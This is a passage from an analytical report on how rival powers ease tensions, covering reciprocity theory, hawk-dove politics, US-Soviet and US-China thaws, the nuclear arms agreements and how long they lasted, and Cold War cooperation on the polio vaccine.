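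Even researchers who find reciprocity find it stronger for hostile acts than for friendly ones. Ward concluded in 1982 that the superpowers' memory of conflict influenced them more than their memory of cooperation. Leng, who studied militarized crises, found in 1993 that states answered coercion in kind more reliably than conciliation. So a government that wants to ease tension may need to make several friendly moves to offset one hostile one.

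Misunderstanding makes easing tension harder. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that the détente of the 1970s collapsed partly because each side thought the other was exploiting its restraint. If both sides retaliate strictly, one mistake can start a cycle of punishment that neither intended. Wu and Axelrod studied such mistakes in 1995 with a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which players made the opposite of their intended move 1 percent of the time. The most successful strategy usually copied the other player's last move but sometimes let a defection go unpunished. Osgood's rule about continuing without an immediate response has a similar effect.

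Reciprocity alone doesn't seem to be enough to ease tension between rivals. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) studied 12 pairs of governments and other parties. They found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with a sustained conflict, but its presence did not predict whether relations would improve in the long run. They concluded that long-term cooperation grew only where the parties responded to each other, to the United States, or to both, though many pairs did so and still made no progress.

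### Hawks, doves and voters

A leader who wants to conciliate a rival also has to stay in power at home. The usual example is President Richard Nixon, whose record as a fierce anti-communist protected him when he went to China in 1972. The argument is that voters know less about the world than their leaders do, so when a dove proposes peace, they can't tell whether conditions favor it or the dove simply likes peace. A hawk would rather not cooperate, so voters infer that a hawk who proposes peace must have good reasons.

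Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested this in April and May 2017 with a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens. Respondents read about an imaginary president in 2027, during high tension with China in the Arctic. The experiment randomly varied whether the president was a hawk or a dove, and whether he withdrew troops and canceled exercises or left things as they were.

Conciliation raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points, but of a hawkish one by only 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, the dove more heavily. If China responded warmly, they rewarded the hawk but still penalized the dove. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) reported a series of such experiments and again found that hawks were in a better domestic position to begin easing tensions.

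But two hawks aren't the ideal pair. Gorbachev was a dove, and he did at least as much as Ronald Reagan to end the Cold War. Goldfien argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An autocratic dove has little need to convince voters, so he is free to act on his preferences. The elites who might remove him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge the policy for themselves.

Goldfien expects foreign governments to see it the same way, preferring a democratic hawk, who can deliver public support, and an autocratic dove, who actually wants a deal. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he "preferred rightists." Goldfien tests the theory on Reagan and Gorbachev and on the peace between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat in the late 1970s. He chose cases that differ in geography, military balance and whether territory was at stake, so that none of these factors could easily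 explain both outcomes. He also chose them partly because both ended in success, so they can show that the mechanism operated but not how often such pairings fail.

### From détente to lasting peace

All of this concerns how a thaw starts. Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends*, follows the process further, through four stages:

1. Unilateral accommodation. A state that faces more threats than it can handle makes a concession to one of its rivals.
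2. Reciprocal restraint. The rival responds, and both sides come to expect further concessions.
3. Societal integration. Trade, travel and contact between officials give more people an interest in good relations.
4. New narratives and identities. Politicians and the public start to describe the old enemy as a friend.

Britain and the United States eased their tension around 1900. Britain was worried about Germany and other rivals, and in 1896 it accepted American demands to arbitrate Venezuela's border with British Guiana. Within about a decade, both governments considered war between them almost unthinkable.

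The process ends in "stable peace," which Kupchan, in the Council on Foreign Relations excerpt, distinguishes from peace that rests on deterrence. Peace between Washington and Moscow rested on deterrence even in the best years of détente. Only the first two stages therefore describe a thaw between powers that remain rivals. In a later review that supports this division, Mattes and Weeks examined shocks, long-standing background conditions and policy initiatives, and concluded that working relations and friendship have considerably different causes.

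Kupchan puts economic ties late in his sequence because he thinks diplomacy, rather than economic interdependence, opens the way to peace. He made this argument in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), a Carnegie Council talk on the book.

### The thaws and the failures compared

The table applies five of the six conditions to four thaws and two failed attempts. Historians could dispute several of the entries.

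| Case | Recent scare | Rough parity | Economic strain | Common adversary | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, 1912 (failed) | Agadir crisis, 1911 | No, Britain led at sea | Both | No | No |
| US and Soviet Union, 1960 (failed) | Berlin, from 1958 | No, US led | Soviet, moderate | No | No |
| US and Soviet Union, 1963 | Cuba, 1962 | No, US led | Soviet, moderate | Partly, China | No |
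| US and Soviet Union, 1969 to 1972 | None between them | Yes | Both | No | Nixon |
| US and China, 1969 to 1972 | Soviet-Chinese border fighting, 1969 | No, US led | Both | Soviet Union | Nixon |
| US and Soviet Union, 1985 to 1987 | War scare, 1983 | Yes | Soviet, severe | No | Gorbachev |

No single condition is present in every thaw and absent from both failures. Economic strain appears in all six cases, so it can't explain why some succeeded. Three of the four thaws had a new leader and neither failure did, but with so few cases this could easily be chance. The table leaves out whether leaders had political room at home to conciliate, because this is hard to measure independently. We tend to say that a leader had room if he conciliated and survived.

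In February 1912, the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss the naval arms race. The two countries had come close to war over Morocco the previous summer, and both were struggling to pay for their battleships. Germany would limit its fleet only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Kydd's reasoning helps explain why Britain wouldn't go further. A Germany that intended to attack France would have valued British neutrality most, so asking for it did nothing to show that Germany was peaceful. The German chancellor wanted an agreement, but Kaiser Wilhelm II sided with his navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, and Germany went ahead with a larger fleet.

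Relations between Britain and Germany improved somewhat before the First World War. The two countries worked together to contain the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, and they reached an agreement over the Baghdad railway in June 1914, but they were at war with each other less than two months later.

Khrushchev made a major concession in January 1960 that failed to ease tension with the United States. He announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, about a third of the Soviet armed forces. But he also said that nuclear missiles made up for the loss, so Washington could see the cut as modernization. On May 1, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The US government said it had lost a weather plane, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot. President Dwight Eisenhower accepted responsibility but wouldn't apologize, and Khrushchev broke up that month's summit in Paris.

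Khrushchev had vouched for Eisenhower's good intentions, and critics in Moscow and Beijing thought him naive. His case complicates Goldfien's theory because Soviet elites could punish him for being too trusting, even though he didn't answer to voters. They removed him in 1964 for several reasons, including his handling of foreign crises.

The most useful comparison is between 1960 and 1963, because much stayed the same. Khrushchev was still in power, the United States still had far more nuclear weapons, and Berlin was still divided. But by 1963 the superpowers had been through the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet quarrel with China had become an open split. That July, talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties broke down in Moscow while American, British and Soviet negotiators were completing the test ban treaty there. Kennedy had also replaced Eisenhower, but relations were very bad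 during his first two years in office. The comparison favors the shared-fear explanation, but not conclusively, because the crisis and the split may each have contributed.

Fear of nuclear war was less immediate in 1969, but both superpowers had other reasons to ease tension. The Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles, and the Vietnam War was draining American money and public support. Soviet leaders wanted Western grain and technology. They were also fighting China on their shared border, and the clashes gave Beijing a reason to seek help from Washington. That year the Nixon administration relaxed limits on trade with and travel to China, and ended regular naval patrols of the Taiwan Strait. These were small, reversible moves of the sort Osgood recommended, and Beijing responded in April 1971 by inviting an American table tennis team.

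The opening to China may also have hurried the Soviets toward détente. Weeks after Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would visit Beijing, Moscow invited him too. But Goldstein and Freeman found a regular response to a third power only in relations between Moscow and Beijing, which is a reason for caution about this explanation. When Washington cooperated more with both, they became more hostile to each other. A common adversary can thus bring two rivals together while worsening relations with the third.

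Most of the change in the 1980s began in Moscow. Gorbachev inherited a weak economy and a war in Afghanistan, and oil prices collapsed in his second year. The United States and the Soviet Union had no common adversary. Fear probably mattered too, since a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed some Soviet officials, and Reagan was troubled to learn that they had thought an attack possible. But Gorbachev's predecessors had faced the same danger and much of the same economic trouble without trying anything like his policy.

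### The truce at Busan

On October 30, 2025, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend much of their trade war for a year. No military crisis preceded the meeting, but each government had learned during 2025 how badly the other could hurt its economy.

In April, Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent. China also began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rare earths are metals used in products such as electric motors and missiles, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. That month, the two governments met in Geneva, where the United States agreed to cut its tariffs to 30 percent and China agreed to cut its to 10 percent.

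Each side soon accused the other of breaking the Geneva agreement. Washington complained that China was slow to approve magnet exports, and Beijing objected to new American restrictions on Chinese chips. Axelrod and Keohane blamed this sort of misunderstanding for the end of the earlier détente, although some violations of the Geneva agreement may have been deliberate. The two sides repaired the agreement at further talks in London in June.

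The worst escalation came in the autumn. In late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. On October 9, China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including a license requirement for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from November 1. At Busan, China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its ownership rule, both for a year. Trump also halved a 20 percent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, and China agreed to resume large purchases of American soybeans. China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, and the United States kept its controls on the most advanced chips.

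Several of the six conditions were present. The United States and China had been through a scare, though an economic one, and could do each other roughly equal harm. American farmers had lost their largest foreign soybean market, while China was dealing with falling prices and a long property slump. The two countries had no common adversary. Trump had returned to office in January, but he was hardly a new leader without a stake in the old policy, since he had started the first tariff war with China in 2018.

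Trump's reputation as a hawk probably gave him political room at home to compromise. Mattes and Weeks had argued in 2018 that it would help him win American voters' support for talks with North Korea. Those talks produced summits but no lasting agreement, so a hawk's advantage at home doesn't guarantee a deal. Xi fits Goldfien's theory less well. He doesn't face competitive elections, but few people in Washington would call him a dove. The theory is only that some pairs of leaders are more likely to succeed, and a one-year truce is a much smaller achievement than ending a rivalry.

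By Kydd's standard, the concessions at Busan also failed to prove good intentions. Either government could restore its controls within weeks, so a hostile government that needed time would have accepted the same terms. Some analysts think each side wanted time to reduce its dependence on the other. A truce like this can hold without trust as long as both governments expect to lose more than they gain by resuming the fight. It therefore depends on China's hold over rare earths and on American control of technology that China needs, and both governments are spending heavily to weaken the other's advantage.

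Each side's fear of the other's trade weapons helped bring about this thaw. In 1963, Kennedy and Khrushchev went on to negotiate about the nuclear danger that had frightened them. The tariff war gave Trump and Xi no similar reason to work together on disease, the climate or AI.

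## What nuclear agreements came out of the US-Soviet thaws, and which lasted?

The Cuban missile crisis gave Washington and Moscow a specific danger to negotiate about, and within a year they had signed their first two nuclear agreements. By 1987 they had signed more than a dozen. Some are still in force, others ended as relations worsened, and one of the most important ended in a year when relations were fairly good.

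### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) traces the direct line between the two capitals to this experience. Officials had suggested such a line as early as 1958, without success. The United States proposed it again in December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963, two months before the Kennedy speech that Etzioni treated as the opening move of the thaw. The crisis therefore explains the hotline better than the speech does. The two governments signed the agreement on June 20, and a teletype link began working on August 30.

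The hotline needed no inspectors, since each side could tell whether the other was answering. But the two sides could use it for threats as well as reassurance. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Lyndon Johnson wrote that he was trying to restrain Israel. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that Israel was still fighting and warned of a clash that would bring "a grave catastrophe," and Johnson moved a fleet toward the Syrian coast. Kissinger later recalled sending a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure." Both countries nevertheless kept the line running through every later quarrel and upgraded it in 1971, 1984 and 2007.

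The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Britain also signed, followed in August 1963. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and allowed underground tests only if no radioactive debris left the country. Negotiators had hoped to ban all tests but couldn't agree on verification. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, because aircraft and satellites could detect the other tests from outside Soviet territory.

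The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before. Kennedy said its primary purpose was "to halt or delay" a Chinese bomb, the historian Melvyn Leffler writes in *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry*. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The treaty is still in force. Soviet underground tests often leaked radioactive material across the country's border, and some American tests did too. President Reagan called the Soviet leaks a violation in an early 1987 directive (State Department, *National Security Decision Directive 260*), but neither side withdrew over the leaks. Two later treaties limited the size of underground explosions. A 1996 treaty would ban all tests, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 (Nikitin, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban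 Treaty*, 2016).

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China's first nuclear test made the danger more concrete, and Soviet leaders also worried that West Germany might want a bomb. Leffler writes that many of Johnson's advisers came to think American and Soviet interests were converging on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

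Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of July 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. The five countries that had tested one before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the UN, inspects nuclear material in the countries without weapons to check that none goes missing. The five nuclear powers don't have to accept these inspections, so the superpowers gave up little.

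The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only partly responsible, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

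The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while half a million American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Seven weeks after the signing, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. President Johnson canceled a summit on limiting missiles, and the Senate postponed its vote on the treaty but approved it in March 1969.

### The agreements of 1972 and 1973

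In May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited either side from defending its whole country against missiles. It allowed each side two small sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A country that builds a missile defense can look as if it is preparing to strike first, and its rival can respond by building more missiles. For example, if two countries have 1,000 missiles each, a surprise attack by one might destroy 700 of the other's. A defense that can stop 300 missiles would be of limited use against a full attack, but it could stop all the missiles the victim has left.

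The second agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. Nixon accepted the lower figure partly because the United States had more bombers and led in putting several warheads on one missile. The freeze didn't cover warheads. Over the following years, the United States finished replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. The replacement added 1,100 warheads but no launchers. The Soviet Union then put several warheads on each of its own, larger missiles.

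Each country verified both agreements with its own satellites, which could count missile silos. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide anything the agreements limited. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met regularly to discuss complaints.

SALT I expired in 1977, but both sides said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a replacement. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years despite a serious Soviet violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States ended the treaty in June 2002 because President George W. Bush wanted a defense against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Relations with Moscow were fairly good at the time. Russia had helped with the American war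 in Afghanistan, and Bush and Putin had signed another arms treaty three weeks earlier.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, achieved much less. Each government promised not to threaten the other with force and to consult it urgently if nuclear war seemed possible. The agreement limited no weapons and contained nothing that satellites or inspectors could check. Four months later, during the Middle East war, Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops to Egypt, and the United States put its forces on high alert without consulting him first.

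### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often bumped into each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and keep a safe distance when spying on it. Crews could see whether the other side was complying, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints.

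Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that after the invasion of Afghanistan, US officials considered postponing the meeting due in Moscow in May 1980. The US Navy had just accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that the meeting was the place to raise such complaints, and that postponing it might let the Soviets claim the United States had broken the agreement. The Americans went but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

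The talks continued through the worst years of the early 1980s. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman, a hawk in the Reagan administration, told reporters that the agreement had "worked very well." He said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped," and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* gives a less flattering account, in which both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their own strategies. It concludes that the agreement only changed the form of the contest and did not ease tension. If so, the two navies behaved more safely without becoming friends, which is evidence that rivals can cooperate on a specific risk while their wider relations stay tense. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the annual meeting took place that year even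 though the US Navy had stopped regular contact with Russia over the annexation of Crimea. The navies met again in Moscow in May 2021. But the U.S. Naval Institute mentions gaps of several years between meetings, and says that Russian attack aircraft flew dangerously close to American warships in the Baltic and Black seas.

### How far linkage worked

Nixon and Kissinger hoped to use Soviet interest in arms control and trade to get help on other problems, above all Vietnam. They held up the missile talks for most of 1969 while looking for signs of Soviet cooperation, then started them in November without having obtained much. The Soviets had limited influence over North Vietnam and didn't want to lose it to China. Nixon also needed an agreement as much as they did, which made it hard to threaten to withhold one. Leffler quotes him complaining that Congress wouldn't pay to continue the arms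 race.

In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam launched a major offensive with Soviet weapons. Nixon responded by bombing the North and mining its main harbor, two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Brezhnev held the summit anyway. This was a partial success for linkage, because Moscow put its relations with Washington ahead of solidarity with an ally. But it also showed that arms control could proceed separately from the war, since the two leaders signed arms agreements while the US was bombing a Soviet ally.

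Linkage worked better over Berlin. West Germany signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 that accepted the postwar borders, but refused to ratify it until the Soviet Union guaranteed access to West Berlin. The four powers that had occupied the city reached an agreement in 1971, and West Germany ratified the treaty the next year. The two issues were closely related, and each side could deliver what the other wanted.

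The White House lost control of its trade policy toward the Soviet Union. Nixon promised Moscow normal tariffs in 1972, but Congress, led by Senator Henry Jackson, made them conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. When the condition became law in January 1975, Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. When the Soviet Union helped Cuba send troops to Angola later that year, Kissinger had few economic rewards left to withhold.

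### SALT II

Jackson had also objected to the unequal numbers in SALT I, and Congress called for equality in any later treaty. This concern about relative gains shaped the next agreement. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974, which satisfied Congress and the Defense Department, according to a paper at the Reagan Library.

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives a ceiling of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers for each side, and a lower ceiling of 1,320 for missiles with multiple warheads. The overall ceiling was to fall to 2,250, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 launchers and bombers, while the United States was already below the limit. Verification would again rely mostly on satellites. Each side could also monitor the radio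 data from the other's missile tests, and the treaty restricted encryption that would prevent this.

Carter's administration had rejected linkage as a formal policy, but senators applied it anyway. Support for the SALT II treaty was already weak when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, which it never held. Carter and Brezhnev still each said they would observe the treaty as long as the other did. Reagan, who had called it "fatally flawed" during his campaign, promised in 1982 not to undercut it. In December 1985 his spokesman announced that the United States would keep observing it after it expired, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

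In May 1986, Reagan decided to stop observing the treaty. In his directive, he gave Soviet violations as the main reason, including a second new type of missile when the treaty allowed only one, and the encryption of nearly all test data. That November, the United States deployed a bomber that put it over one of the treaty's limits. It had observed the unratified treaty through the most hostile years of the decade, and abandoned it when relations were improving.

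### The INF Treaty

When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev insisted on a single package covering every nuclear issue, including strict limits on Reagan's missile defense program. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev took the intermediate-range missiles out of the package, and the two leaders signed a treaty on them in December.

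The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. More than two-thirds were Soviet, so the treaty was also a fairly credible sign that the Soviet Union wanted to cooperate.

Verification of the INF Treaty went far beyond satellite monitoring. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy missiles, visited bases at short notice, and kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories. They also had to tell the prohibited SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors could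 therefore check a missile without seeing how its warheads worked, which eased the conflict between verification and secrecy.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither side still had inspectors who could settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which the treaty didn't bind, had built many missiles of the prohibited kind.

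### What survived Afghanistan?

The main nuclear agreements already in operation in December 1979 outlasted the worst of the hostility that followed. New commitments suffered most. The Senate never voted on SALT II, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons and all nuclear tests stopped. Inertia probably explains part of the difference, because a president has to act to end an existing agreement, while a new treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

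Whether an agreement lasted seems to depend more on how easy violations are to notice than on formal verification. SALT II had the most elaborate monitoring rules of any US-Soviet treaty up to that time, while the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement had no inspectors. Nobody can hide an explosion in the atmosphere, or keep the crew of the other ship from noticing a near-collision. A weapons laboratory is much easier to hide, as the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

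Routine contact between professionals helped when they had the authority to fix the problem. An admiral could order his captains to keep their distance. The officials on the Standing Consultative Commission kept meeting, and held a special session in July 1986 on Reagan's SALT II decision, but they couldn't reverse that decision or demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Mutual interest best explains which agreements lasted, though the argument is circular if an agreement's survival is the only evidence of that interest. We can identify the interest independently for the hotline and the naval rules, because neither government would have gained from an accidental war, and a navy that harassed its rival could expect the same treatment within days. Limits on weapons are more fragile because new technology or a third country can change what a government wants. The ABM Treaty ended when the United States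 wanted more missile defenses than the treaty allowed. The INF Treaty ended after Washington accused Russia of building a prohibited missile, at a time when many American officials wanted such missiles for use against China.

### Did the thaws produce the treaties?

The table lists the main agreements alongside the state of relations when the two sides signed them. It also includes several minor agreements and two later ones.

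| Year | Agreement | Relations | Limits on the two arsenals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Berlin dispute, with a brief easing | None |
| 1963 | Hotline, Limited Test Ban Treaty | Thaw after Cuba | Tests only |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Thaw, strained by Vietnam | No nuclear weapons in orbit |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Thaw, strained by Vietnam | None |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty, SALT I | Height of the thaw | Missile defenses, launchers |
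| 1972 | Incidents at Sea | Height of the thaw | None |
| 1973 | Prevention of Nuclear War | Height of the thaw | None |
| 1979 | SALT II | Thaw nearly over | Launchers, bombers |
| 1984 | Hotline upgrade | Very bad | None |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Thaw | A whole class of missiles |
| 1991 | START I | Thaw | Launchers, bombers, warheads |
| 2010 | New START | Brief US-Russian thaw | Launchers, bombers, warheads |

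Leffler argues that cooperation ran through the whole rivalry. In his account, presidents from Truman to Reagan saw competition as a means to peace and prosperity, and cooperated when cooperation served those ends better. He counts informal restraint as well as treaties, and much of that restraint came when relations were terrible. Truman and Eisenhower didn't attack China directly during the Korean War, and Stalin tried to hide his help to the other side. Eisenhower didn't intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, and Kennedy secretly removed American missiles from Turkey after the Cuban crisis.

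The table supports Leffler on cooperation that demanded little of either side. The Antarctic Treaty kept weapons out of a place where neither side had much use for them, and the 1984 hotline upgrade added a fax machine. The agreements that limited the two arsenals all came during thaws, although SALT II came at the very end of one. Leffler notes that Nixon and Kissinger attached little importance to the treaties on biological weapons and the seabed. A list of treaties can make cooperation look steadier than it was, because it counts the addition of a fax machine and the destruction of 2,692 missiles as one agreement each.

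But the thaws may not have caused the arms limits. In 1972 both governments wanted to save money, and rough parity meant that neither expected to win the arms race. Those conditions could have produced SALT I and the thaw separately, so even if every arms treaty had come in a year of excellent relations, that would not show that the thaws caused the treaties. Arms limits may also have helped to improve relations. Khrushchev expected the test ban to do so, and told Kennedy that it could lead to the end of the Cold War.

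The strongest evidence that near-disaster was the common cause comes from 1963. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy had offered versions of one in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected them all, then accepted very similar terms in July 1963. As the Cuban missile crisis ended, he had written to Kennedy that "evil has brought some good," because people now felt the threat of nuclear war more clearly. Leffler also thinks the crisis chastened Kennedy. But the open break between Moscow and Beijing gave Khrushchev another reason to deal with Washington.

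Near-disaster explains the later agreements less well. Fear of a Chinese or German bomb lay behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no US-Soviet crisis immediately preceded either that treaty or SALT I. The INF Treaty came four years after the war scare of 1983, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader. The hotline upgrade doesn't fit either, because Reagan proposed it in May 1983, six months before the scare. So the lasting interests Leffler describes seem to explain why there was always something to agree on, and a scare was one of several things that could persuade leaders to make the concessions a serious agreement required.

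### New START and the Shenzhen meeting

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In another case of linkage, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. It stopped taking part in verification but said it would keep to the limits.

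New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no agreement to limit the two countries' long-range weapons for the first time in decades. Putin had offered to keep observing the limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump rejected the offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

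On the day the treaty expired, ending the limits on their arsenals, the two countries agreed to restore high-level contact between their militaries, which they had suspended in 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). The contact is meant to help them avoid accidents. In September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement treaty should have started "yesterday," according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

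Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026, the first meeting of its kind. Their joint statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and, last, nuclear weapons. They agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they set no limits on those weapons and announced no steps toward any.

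Neither promise is very new. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the statement about nuclear war in 1985, and all five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Kimball notes that the same five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Trump called Putin "my friend" in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), but as of December the United States was not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China.

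China may have softened its position on nuclear arms control slightly. It had held one meeting on the subject with the United States in November 2023, then refused to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but didn't repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump gave a less encouraging account of China's position, telling Fox News that morning that China would stop its buildup if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do." That cut would more than halve the American stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads, while China, which has several hundred, would only have to stop building more.

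## Did cooperation on disease and pollution depend on good relations?

In 1851, France and eleven other governments met in Paris to agree on quarantine rules against cholera. It took seven conferences and 41 years to produce a treaty with lasting effect, the Venice convention of 1892, which covered ships passing through the Suez Canal. Several of these governments fought each other in the meantime, but two other problems did more to delay agreement, and détente would have solved neither. Delegates disagreed about whether cholera passed from person to person, and Britain resisted quarantines that would delay its ships from India.

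The United States and the Soviet Union are a better test, because their relations improved and worsened several times while they worked on disease and pollution. The treaties that limited their nuclear arsenals all came during thaws. Vaccines and clean air didn't weaken either side's defenses, so we might expect joint work on them to depend less on good relations.

### The polio vaccine

In January 1956, the virologist Mikhail Chumakov and two Soviet colleagues arrived in the United States to learn about polio vaccines. Stalin had denied that the Soviet Union had polio, but his successors decided they could no longer ignore the epidemics. The Americans admitted the visitors on the condition that they travel only by train, according to Distillations' *Political Ills* (2016). In Cincinnati, Chumakov befriended Albert Sabin, who was developing an oral vaccine from live but weakened virus. Sabin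 needed a place to test it because so many Americans had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine.

Sabin visited Moscow that June, after the FBI had interrogated him twice. He then asked to send the Soviets samples of his virus. The Defense Department warned that the Soviets could turn the samples into weapons, but the State Department approved the shipment.

Chumakov tested the vaccine on 20,000 children in 1958 and gave it to more than 15 million people in 1959. By the end of 1960, another 77 million children in the Soviet Union and 23 million in Eastern Europe had received it. The trials had no control groups, and American scientists dismissed the results at a conference in Washington. But the vaccine worked, and most of the world later adopted it.

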